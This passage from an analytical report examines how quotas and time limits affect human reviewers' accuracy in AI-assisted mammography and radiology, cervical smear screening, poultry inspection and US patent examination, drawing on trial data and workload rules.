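Such cases discourage radiologists from rushing, but pay tied to the number of scans rewards speed. *Radiologist burnout* describes how falling fees have increased the pressure to produce more units to maintain income. The lawsuits are also an unreliable check on speed, because lawyers look at reading times only after something has gone wrong, and the radiologist is blamed for a workload that an employer may have set.

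AI adds another record for lawyers to use. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's harm were the same in both versions. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability. A department that allows time for only one reading saves money on every scan but leaves its radiologists more exposed to liability when they wrongly disagree with the AI.

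### How AI changes the time for each scan

AI can change a radiologist's time budget by sorting scans, drafting reports or replacing another reader. Software that only marks suspicious areas may save no time. In one comparison cited in *ESR Essentials*, guidance on AI in breast imaging, such software made radiologists slightly more accurate, but their reading times were practically the same (146 and 149 seconds).

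Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the use of AI to sort mammograms at 12 breast-screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read every set of mammograms, and each could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the examinations that the AI rated least suspicious as "normal". It also had a feature its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist judged a set of images clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert and prompted the radiologist to look again.

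The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The researchers could not time radiologists who read without the AI viewer, so they cannot say how much of the difference the tags caused. Clear mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, but a radiologist who sees "normal" before opening the images may also look less carefully because of anchoring. With the safety net, by contrast, the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's opinion.

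The alerts took little time. They appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, fewer than 1 in 100. At 99 seconds each, these examinations would have taken about 61 hours in total. A single reading of each of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, at their mean of 39 seconds, would take nearly 1,700 hours. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and rejected the rest, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 of the examinations tagged normal for joint discussion, and 20 of these women were found to have cancer.

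By these numbers, radiologists found far more cancers per hour spent on alerts than per hour spent on the normal pile, though the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without an alert. The 20 cancers exclude any that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Those would surface later, and Eisemann and colleagues report only detection and recall.

Draft reports save radiologists time on writing as well as on looking at scans. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues had three readers, two of them trainees, report 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or an AI-style draft. The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the draft, a saving of 24%. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts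 and 0.38 without, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

The study used 30 drafted reports, so it could have missed a considerable increase in errors. One reader took longer on average with the drafts. Several of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company. They measured errors in the finished reports, not the share of planted errors that readers found. Because the readers had no quota, the study could not test whether hurried readers would sign a wrong draft instead of correcting it.

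### Screening with one reader instead of two

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and discuss them if either sees something suspicious. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes how AI can replace one of the two, for all women or only for those at low risk. The strongest test of this is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

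*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading workload by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

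Higher detection does not establish that readers miss fewer cancers, since some of the extra ones found might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, in the full trial of nearly 106,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher. Their estimate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

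Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared in that time. They may have been slower-growing cancers that were useful to find early, or cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The European panel favours the first explanation because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of cancers found at later screening rounds would help to show which explanation is right.

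Results from other programmes go in the same direction, but the studies had weaker designs. The table compares MASAI with the German study and Danish results reported in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Programme | Design | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | With AI | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | 5.0 | 6.4 | −44% |
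| Eisemann and colleagues, Germany | Observational; radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not measured against the comparison group |
| Danish programme | Before and after AI | 7.0 | 8.2 | −33.5% |

In the German study, radiologists used the AI viewer more often for examinations that the AI had tagged normal, which could have distorted the comparison. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the system's manufacturer, adjusted for this. A before-and-after comparison such as the Danish one cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed. In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of the two readers with AI for every woman. This found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The same study also kept both radiologists and added AI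 as an extra reader, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as better than ordinary double reading. This arrangement can improve detection but frees no posts, because it removes no human reading.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown higher detection. The software version also matters. On Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Neither gave it to more than about 45% of interval cancers, which are the hardest to see. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would therefore read the scans for more than half of interval cancers.

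These results are an exception to the pattern of less human attention leading to more missed errors. The programmes removed some readings and kept or improved detection, while radiologists in the 2015 pilot had to do every reading in half the time. None of these trials tested a screening programme that adopted AI and then raised its daily quota, which would combine fewer readings with less time for each.

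### Where the saved time goes

The trials do not report whether radiologists spent the time they saved on harder cases or on more scans. The limited evidence suggests that more scans will take up much of it. Eisemann and colleagues mention a shortage of radiologists and new recommendations to screen women in their forties and early seventies, which would add examinations. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that one hospital's on-call workload quadrupled between 2006 and 2020 with no increase in on-call radiologists. In the survey *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, staff who handled more CT examinations a week spent less time on each participant. The researchers suggest that busier centres may be more efficient, but staff cutting corners would produce the same correlation.

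AI may also create work. The 2021 analysis *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* estimated that the applications in more than 86% of the AI studies it examined would increase radiologists' workload, mainly through extra processing and interpretation. That estimate predates the screening trials and today's drafting tools. Waite and colleagues raise a different possibility. If AI can do half the work and employers cut radiologists to save money, those who remain could have larger caseloads than before, even if more than half of them keep their jobs.

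The size of a safe staffing cut also depends on whether the employer measures workload in readings or minutes. In MASAI, about 90% of the examinations went to one reader and 10% to two, an average of 1.1 readings each instead of 2. That is 45% fewer readings, close to the published 44% reduction in workload, so the published figure appears to count readings. The eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which are probably the quickest, so reading time probably fell by less than 44%.

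In the AI group of the German study, examinations tagged normal made up 59% of the total but took only 46% of the reading time, because they averaged 39 seconds each, against 67 seconds for the others. If a programme stopped having people read them and cut radiologists' hours by 59% to match, radiologists would have about 50 seconds for each remaining examination instead of the 67 it needs. That is a quarter less time for the women most likely to have cancer. Radiologists would also see fewer normal images. *Radiologist burnout* describes these images as a way for radiologists to recalibrate and remember normal anatomy, and seeing them may help prevent the loss of skill that can follow reliance on AI.

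## Cervical smears and poultry lines: inspection work with legal speed limits

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have worked under a legal speed limit for decades, although the leading reviewers of research on radiologists' reading speed doubt that anyone could set a sensible limit for radiologists. A smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells that could lead to cancer. She sends suspicious slides to a pathologist and signs out the normal ones herself. Laboratories rescreen at least 10% of the slides that pass as normal, so a slide she has misread may never be checked again.

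The limit followed a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

Under the federal regulation (42 CFR 493.1274), a screener may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories, and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine up to 50. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a limit for each screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it every six months.

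In *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016) acknowledged on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the limit of 100 slides came from expert opinion. The personal limits were meant to correct for differences between people, but a laboratory inspector told Paxton that 95% to 99% of screeners were assigned the maximum, and that he had never inspected a laboratory that had noticed its own breaches. When a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory must rescreen every slide that person examined that day.

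### How a computer doubled the limit

In 2003, the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields, for the screener to examine. If she sees nothing abnormal in them, she can sign the slide out as normal; otherwise she must examine the whole slide, which takes several times as long. The FDA allowed screeners up to 200 slides a day with this system. In 2008, it allowed up to 170 with a competitor, FocalPoint, which shows ten fields.

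Faison (2012), an FDA scientist, explained where these numbers came from in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*. The trials had to show only that computer-aided screening was as accurate as manual screening, because everyone expected it to be faster. The trial teams recorded how many slides each screener examined and for how long. They excluded days with less than four hours of screening and the data of screeners whose accuracy fell. They then took an hourly rate near the top of the remaining range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

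Excluding people who became less accurate makes some sense, since the aim was to find the fastest safe pace, but it means that the maximum for everyone was based on the people who coped best. Elsheikh (2012), who chaired a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, pointed out that no screener in the trials had worked at the highest daily rates. The top average in the ThinPrep trial, a rate of 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for 4.2 hours and so examined about 120.

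Elsheikh also calculated that a workload of 200 slides allows 144 seconds per slide, of which handling the slide and using the records system take about 91. The remaining 53 seconds have to cover 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

Faison's defence was that the FDA had meant the figure as an upper limit, not a normal day's work. Laboratories did not necessarily treat it that way. A pathologist told Paxton she had heard rumours of owners making screeners finish 200 slides before going home, though she knew of nobody who did this.

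### Counting a mixed day

The manufacturers' instructions were unclear about how to count a slide that a screener examined twice, first in the selected fields and then in full. Many laboratories counted it once, and Faison showed why this was wrong. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full review. At that rate, if a full review takes 4.8 minutes and 200 slides fill a 480-minute day, the selected fields must take about 1.35 minutes a slide, and a slide examined both ways about 6.15. A screener who finds 60 slides that need both could examine only 142 slides in a day, including those 60.

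In 2010, the FDA adopted simpler and stricter weights. FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* counts a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if she examines it fully by hand, and as one and a half if she does both. The total may not exceed 100. One of its examples is a day of mixed work:

| Type of slide | Slides | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
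| Conventional smears, examined by hand | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based samples, examined by hand | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Imaged slides, selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Imaged slides, selected fields and then in full | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Total | 115 | | 95 |

If six of the 60 slides in the third row had also needed a full review, the total would be 101 and the screener would have broken the limit. For someone who works only with the imager, the rule amounts to

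most slides in a day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + share that need a full review)

With the trial's 22%, the maximum is 138 slides, well below the original 200. A screener who finds nothing suspicious may still examine 200.

These weights give a screener fewer slides when more of them need a closer look, which a simple quota does not do. Some laboratory staff object that a second look should not count as a whole extra slide, because the screener already has an impression of the slide. Counting it as less would reduce the time allowed for the slides most likely to be abnormal. The weights also only cap the workload, so scoring screeners by the number of slides they finish would still reward skipping full reviews.

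### What happened when screeners sped up

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory in Indianapolis. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three screeners using the ThinPrep imager for eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for a further increase of about 15%, but stressed that this was not a quota. Other screeners rechecked every slide.

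| | Usual speed | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes a slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The published figures for the final phase are inconsistent. The three screeners' counts add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. That is still a fall, but chance alone would produce one this large about 2% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than the paper reports. The rise in missed cases, from 11 to 21, was not statistically significant (P = .08). The researchers made it significant by tripling both counts, on the grounds that rechecking catches only about 30% of misses. The true number of misses may well be higher, but multiplying the counts adds no evidence.

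Other results support their interpretation. Among the slides that screeners marked as borderline, the share that tested positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. This suggests the screeners had stopped reporting the less obvious cases. In interviews, they said they had set themselves a quota anyway, and two had used a timer. They had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led to a full review and had stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides, because it took too long. They felt guilty and did not think they could keep up the pace.

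The study was small, with three people over eight weeks, and the fast phase always came last. A second study of the same design, with three screeners using FocalPoint, found a similar pattern. Elsheikh reports that as their output rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share they examined in full fell from 38% to 19%, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

The Indianapolis screeners' fastest pace was also legal. They spent an average of 6.7 hours a day on slides, and the limit for that time is 84 slides. By the FDA's later weights, their fastest pace of 118.5 slides, with 20.1% examined in full, counts as 83, and their normal pace counts as 66.

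Elsheikh (2015) describes a review by Renshaw and colleagues that compared studies of the ThinPrep imager at different workloads, counting each slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, screeners found more high-grade abnormalities (the most serious precancerous changes) with the imager than without it, and above 103 this advantage disappeared. In most missed cases in the research, at least one of the fields the computer had selected contained abnormal cells that the screener did not recognise.

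The imager's advantage may depend on how rushed manual screening was. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* pooled data from three large trials of automated devices. At sites where people screened at least ten slides an hour by hand, automated screening detected 40% more high-grade abnormalities than manual screening. At slower sites, it detected slightly fewer. Ten slides an hour is 80 in an eight-hour day, which is within the legal limit. A machine can therefore look better when compared with hurried people than with people who have enough time.

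### Recommendations below the limit

In 2011, Elsheikh's task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count and screen for at most seven hours a day. If a fifth of the slides need a full review, that limit allows 100 actual slides. The task force also recommended that screeners examine at least 15% of imaged slides in full, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. This minimum counters the most common shortcut, though a hurried screener could meet it by choosing easy slides. Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations, including ASCT (2012), the screeners' association. ASCP (2012), which represents pathologists and laboratory staff, told a federal advisory committee that the legal limits were too high and a potential safety risk.

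The federal maximum was still 100 when Gutierrez addressed the same committee in 2016. He presented timings of 102 screeners by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The median full manual review took close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit assumes, but Gutierrez noted that a limit based on the slowest quarter might have to be lower than 100.

He proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update from her recent working times. This would suit screeners who are naturally slow or fast, but it could also reward hurrying. A screener who sped up for a few weeks would get lighter weights and could then examine more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would limit the problem.

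### Newer AI systems

Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep imager, now sells Genius, a system that replaces the microscope with a screen. An AI model analyzes an image of the whole slide and displays a gallery of the cells it ranks as most relevant. The main gallery has 30 images, with up to 30 more available, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. The screener must review the entire gallery and can look at the rest of the slide. Hologic's instructions for use, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), tell supervisors to set individual workload limits.

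The instructions also report a trial in which teams at four laboratories examined the same 1,994 slides by hand, with the older imager and with Genius. The teams detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers with Genius and 74.0% by hand, but also raised more false alarms with Genius. Detection of a broader category that includes milder abnormalities was 17 percentage points higher with Genius at one laboratory and 7 points lower at another. The teams always used Genius last, after seeing the same slides twice, with at least two weeks between reviews. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, far more than in routine screening, where the rarer abnormal slides may be easier to miss.

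Genius saves a lot of time in routine work. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, had two screener-pathologist pairs examine 1,500 consecutive cases at a Texas laboratory with both Genius and an older imager. Two of the researchers worked for Hologic. Average time per case was 138 seconds with the older imager and 70 with Genius. The pairs agreed with the original diagnosis less often with Genius (91.5% against 94.8%), mainly because they marked more normal slides as abnormal. They identified 74 of the 87 abnormal cases with Genius and 66 with the older imager, a difference that was not statistically significant.

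Hologic advertises that a Genius review counts as half a slide. On that basis, the limit is 200 cases in eight hours, or 144 seconds each, about twice the time reviewers took in the Texas study. A laboratory could not legally use all the time saved for larger caseloads unless regulators counted each review as less than half a slide. The study doesn't show whether that would be safe, because its reviewers did not have to keep up that pace all day.

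### Poultry lines

In poultry slaughter, company employees do the first check, but federal law requires a government inspector to examine every carcass. Under one older inspection system for chickens, each inspector examined up to 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds, and plant workers trimmed or discarded birds on the inspector's instructions.

In the late 1990s, the Agriculture Department began a pilot programme in which plant employees sorted the birds and removed defective ones before the inspector saw them. A 2014 rule offered other plants a similar arrangement, called the New Poultry Inspection System. This system puts one inspector at the end of each line, which may run at up to 140 birds a minute. That leaves 0.43 seconds a bird, a quarter of the earlier time. Plants from the pilot could continue at 175 a minute, or 0.34 seconds a bird, and in 2018 the department began granting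 other plants waivers to run at this speed. In March 2025, it said it would extend the waivers and begin work on rules to make higher speeds permanent.

The department mainly argues that inspectors cannot see bacteria such as salmonella, and that if fewer of them stand at the line, more can check hygiene and take samples elsewhere in the plant. In 2014, it predicted that this would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, argues that the pilot plants showed that higher speeds are safe. The inspectors' union objects that nobody can properly examine a bird in a fraction of a second.

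The pilot was a weaker basis for the change than its length suggests. In a 2013 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not thoroughly evaluated the pilot projects over time and did not require plants to train the employees who took over the sorting. The prediction about illnesses came from a model and depended on how inspectors used the time they gained, so it does not show that they catch as many defective birds at the faster speed.

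In both industries, regulators allowed less time for the required check because a machine or a company had already made a first pass. The cytology rule gives a screener more time when she finds something suspicious, but every bird on a poultry line gets the same fraction of a second. An inspector who wants a longer look must have the line slowed or stopped, which holds up the whole plant.

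## Patent examiners: what happens when the hours per application shrink

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) have to work faster almost every time the office promotes them, whereas the Indianapolis screeners sped up for a few weeks because researchers asked them to. Two law professors have studied the effect in more than a million decisions. No software recommended a decision to these examiners, so the case isolates the effect of time as well as the records of a working office allow.

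An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent. She reads the application, searches for prior art (earlier patents and publications that describe the same or similar ideas) and compares the two. If she finds grounds to refuse, she explains them in a letter called an office action. The applicant can then amend the application or argue back, sometimes over several rounds. On average, an examiner spends about 19 hours on each application.

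### How the office sets an examiner's hours

USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a slide presentation, explains the calculation. Each field of technology has a standard number of hours per application, currently between about 19 and 35. The office adjusts this for the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, known as the General Schedule (GS):

hours per application = standard hours for the field ÷ grade factor

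A patent examiner's hours per application are the standard hours for the technical field divided by a factor that rises with grade. The factor is 0.7 for a junior examiner at GS-7, 1 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14, where an examiner can sign off all her own decisions. In a field with a standard of 35 hours, the GS-7 examiner has 50 hours per application and the GS-14 examiner has 26. In 2025, examiners spent about 62 of every 80 working hours on examination. At that rate, the quota is about 1.2 applications every two weeks for the GS-7 examiner and 2.4 for the GS-14 examiner.

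The office presumably expects examiners to work faster as they gain experience. But it had little evidence that they sped up by this much, since it barely changed the allotments between 1976 and 2010, when it added two hours to every application.

### Following examiners through their promotions

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) compares each examiner's decisions at different grades, using 1.16 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because those who stay and win promotion may have granted patents more readily all along.

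Supervisors assign applications largely at random within units of eight to fifteen examiners, so a newly promoted examiner should not suddenly receive better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman also adjusted for the calendar year, since the office's grant rate changes over time. Because examiners are promoted at different points in their careers, the researchers could separate the effect of a new grade from that of another year on the job.

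An examiner's experience is the current year minus the year she started, so a model that already adjusts for the person and the year cannot also adjust for exact years of experience. Frakes and Wasserman therefore grouped experience into two-year blocks. The table gives their estimates with and without these blocks, along with the hours per application in a simple field and a complex one (patents on AI inventions).

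| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI inventions | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

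Over the whole period, examiners granted 68% of applications. Halving an examiner's hours was associated with an increase of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, depending on how the model treats experience.

The examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 55% of the prior art listed on a granted patent, and the applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5.1 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2.0 points after adjusting for experience. The measure is crude because it covers only granted patents, and the mix of those changed as examiners granted more.

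The best evidence that the extra patents were weaker comes from the European and Japanese patent offices, where many applicants also apply. Both offices have similar standards to the US office but spend more on each application. They both allowed 44% of the US patents in the comparison. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those they granted at GS-7. Foreign offices can be wrong too, and Frakes and Wasserman do not claim that any particular patent was invalid.

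### Time or seniority

Promotion shortens an examiner's time budget, but it also brings higher pay, more status and eventually freedom from supervision, any of which could make the examiner more lenient.

The grant rate jumped when an examiner reached GS-14 and then drifted down, and after more than eight years at that grade it was over 5 points lower than at the start. If seniority itself made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept climbing between promotions. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, because examiners also receive pay rises within a grade that leave their hours unchanged. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners slowly learn to build better rejections until the next promotion cuts the time they have to do so.

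Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. Supervisors formally give up some control at the last two steps in the table. If that explained the entire increase at both steps, it would account for 3.7 of the 10.3 points in the more cautious estimate, leaving 6.6. Supervisors may also informally check people less after earlier promotions, which the data cannot show. However, the rejections that take longest to write became rarer, while rejections on other grounds levelled off. A slacking examiner would have less reason to cut back on one kind in particular.

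Examiners who rose quickly tended to grant fewer patents than those who rose slowly, which makes it less likely that the office was promoting people just as they were becoming more generous. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two characteristics of applicants that examiners cannot influence. The share that had already filed abroad did not change meaningfully with promotion, and the share that were large organisations was nearly flat from GS-11 onwards. This supports the assumption that the applications stayed similar.

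This evidence is weaker than an experiment that assigned hours at random, and the estimates for the lowest grades rely on the few examiners who stayed in them for more than a year. Still, seniority alone is a poor explanation for a grant rate that jumps at each promotion and falls in between.

### Why short time produces grants

Under US law, an application is presumed to deserve a patent until the examiner shows otherwise. If her time runs out before she has found and explained a reason to refuse, she is supposed to grant the patent.

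Obviousness is the most laborious ground for rejecting a patent application. The examiner has to find a document that covers part of the invention, find others that cover the rest, and explain why a skilled person would have thought of combining them. A grant needs almost no explanation. Each application also earns her the same two credits towards her quota however it ends, so a long argument with the applicant takes more time without earning more credits.

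As in the override arithmetic, only the decision that needs reasons takes extra time. Granting a patent is the quicker choice for an examiner, just as accepting the recommendation is in a benefits office. Time pressure therefore pushes people towards whichever outcome needs less work, which in another office could be a refusal.

The asymmetry has limits, because a rejection can also be hasty. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Frakes and Wasserman found in other work that examiners often write rushed, weak rejections near deadlines. These rejections earn the examiner a credit, but the applicant can argue back, so they usually delay the decision. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports "cut-and-paste rejections" and concludes that extra time alone would not guarantee more thorough work.

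The patent studies can't show how people respond to a machine's recommendation, because an examiner starts without a suggested answer that could anchor her or that she could trust too much. She also has hours for each application, while many reviewers of automated decisions get minutes or seconds, and halving 45 hours may not have the same effect as halving six minutes. But the studies add to the laboratory experiments by providing evidence that trained professionals, working over years on decisions with real consequences, approve more applications when a quota tightens.

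### What more time would cost

In 2001, the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the patent office was "rationally ignorant". Few patents ever matter commercially, so it may be cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the office to examine every application well. He had to guess how many bad patents would be prevented by giving examiners more time.

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guesses with estimates from the promotion data. They calculated the annual effect of doubling every examiner's hours:

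| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Extra examiner time (7.7 million hours) | −660 |
| Fewer patent lawsuits | +491 |
| Fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board | +112 |
| Lower lawyers' fees while applications are pending | +301 |
| Net saving | +244 |

For the lawsuit figure, Frakes and Wasserman assumed that the office would grant 27% fewer patents and that 44% fewer would end up in court, at an average cost of about $235,000 for each patent in each case. Because lawsuits come years later, they discounted the saving by 3% a year. At a 7% discount rate, it would be $402 million.

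The result depends on an assumed saving in lawyers' fees, because better first reviews would save 0.56 rounds of letters per application. Without that saving, the benefits come to $603 million, less than the estimated cost of $660 million. A Jotwell review also raises the question of whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality, and whether the cost estimate is too low given that the office was budgeting nearly $3 billion for its patent work.

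Another assumption is that the effect of promotions can be extrapolated to longer hours than any examiner had. Doubling the allotment would give GS-14 examiners, who handle 59% of the work, roughly the hours they had at GS-7, so the data cover that change. But it would give junior examiners far more time than anyone in the data had. The earlier paper proposed a smaller change, giving everyone GS-7 hours, which would cost about $130 million and save at least $161 million in litigation.

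Both estimates leave out the harm that invalid patents do by keeping prices high and blocking competitors. Including it would strengthen the case for giving examiners more time, but nobody has a reliable figure. The estimates are useful for the override question mainly because they count the cost of missed errors, which a staffing budget usually leaves out.

### Targets, staffing and AI in 2025 and 2026

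In answers to the US Senate, USPTO said that from October 2019 it had added hours for the examiners who had the least time, and that it planned further increases for 2020. Today's allotments therefore differ from those in the study.

In October 2025, the US patent office raised the share of the production target an examiner must meet for a satisfactory rating from 95% to 100%. For someone working at the minimum, this cuts the time per application by 5%. At GS-15, the office also raised the grade factor from 1.35 to 1.45, and the two changes together cut the time by about 12%, roughly as much as a promotion does. If the effect Frakes and Wasserman found scales down in proportion, a 5% cut would raise the grant rate by about 1 to 1.9 percentage points. Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog, notes that the government had removed the examiners' union rights a month earlier, which made the changes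 easier to impose.

The office also cut some of the extra time it gives examiners for particular tasks. Applicants may submit lists of documents for the examiner to consider. Examiners now get an additional hour after 50 documents, while the old threshold was 10 pages. They get one hour for interviewing the applicant and need a supervisor's approval for more. Many lawyers read this as a limit of one interview, but Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026) reports that the office has since said second interviews remain available.

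One cut in examiners' time affects work that resembles reviewing a recommendation. In about 8,500 applications a year, another country's patent office has already found at least some of the claims allowable. Examiners now earn 1.5 credits for each of these instead of 2, which gives them a quarter less time. They grant such applications in their first letter about twice as often as others. The foreign office may have filtered out weak applications, or examiners may be relying on its opinion, and the grant rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

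To protect quality, supervisors must now check the main claims in every first letter from senior examiners before it goes out. They also review four letters per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. These checks should catch some hasty grants, but they take up supervisors' time. Some examiners interviewed for *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) expected quality to slip anyway.

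The higher targets are meant to reduce the backlog. *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, reports that unexamined applications fell from 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025 and was still 7.6% in August 2026. If examiners keep leaving at that rate, GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its goal of under 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031.

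The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that heavier workloads and less training could cause examiners to keep leaving. The office is trying to hire more examiners, but each departure leaves more work for those who remain. It is also unclear whether the office would notice a fall in quality. An earlier GAO report, *Intellectual Property*, found that the office had changed its appraisals in 2021 to emphasise quality but had never evaluated whether quality improved.

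AI has so far helped mainly with searching. Since about 2021, examiners have had a tool that finds similar documents, and a pilot that began in October 2025 sends applicants a list of up to ten relevant documents before examination starts. Mondaq's *USPTO's AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants* points out that better searches might not shorten the process, because stronger prior art could lead to more rounds of argument.

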